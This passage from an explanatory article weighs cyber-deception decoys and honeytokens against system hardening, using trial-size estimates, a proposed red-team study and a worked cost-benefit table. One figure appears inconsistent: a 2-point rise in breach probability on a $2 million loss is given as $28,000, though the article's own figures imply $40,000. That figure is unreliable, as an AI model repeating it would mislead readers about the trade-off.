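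Serious breaches are also so rare that a fair trial would have to be large. Suppose that 5 per cent of organisations suffer one each year and that deception would halve the rate. Researchers would need about 900 organisations with deception and 900 without to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result after a year. If the NCSC's 121 organisations had been split evenly, researchers could have expected about three breaches in the group without deception and one or two in the group with it.

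Researchers could get an answer sooner by hiring red teams to attack live networks, some with decoys and some without. They could measure how long each attack took, whether it succeeded and how many hours the defenders spent on it. This would measure both sides' effort in the same study, though it would not show how criminals choose their targets.

### Would hardening be a better use of the money?

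A company that spends money on deception can't spend it on other defences. Assured Intelligence (2024) quotes Dimitri Chichlo, head of security at BforeAI, who would rather invest in technology that disrupts attacks well before they reach their target. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, that organisations have tolerated weaknesses for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit them on an unprecedented scale. Horne also said that AI helps defenders find and fix weaknesses faster, which should make hardening better value.

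Cantelli-Forti and colleagues say that a defender should spend money on deception only if it costs less than the loss it prevents. This condition does not include the attacker's costs. They matter to the defender only if they reduce that loss, for example because the attacker gives up or the delay gives the security team time to act.

In an example with invented figures, a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of a breach that would cost it $2 million, so its expected annual loss is $200,000. Hardening would cost $50,000 and cut the chance of a breach to 6 per cent. Decoys would cost $30,000, including staff time, and cut the expected loss from breaches by 30 per cent, because the team would catch some intruders early.

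| Investment | Cost | Reduction in expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening alone | $50,000 | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Decoys alone | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Decoys added after hardening | $30,000 | $36,000 | $6,000 |
| Decoys added after hardening, with half the benefit because of missed alarms | $30,000 | $18,000 | −$12,000 |

Decoys are worth less after hardening because there are fewer breaches left for them to detect. They could also leave the company worse off if false confidence in them made it careless about patching. If the chance of a breach rose from 6 to 8 per cent as a result, the company's expected loss would rise by $28,000, more than the $6,000 it had gained.

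The decision is different for a system the company cannot patch, such as an old machine whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. The NCSC found that deception can help organisations see what is happening on such systems. If isolating or replacing the machine would disrupt the company's work too much, a few honeytokens may be the cheapest way to find out that somebody has broken in.
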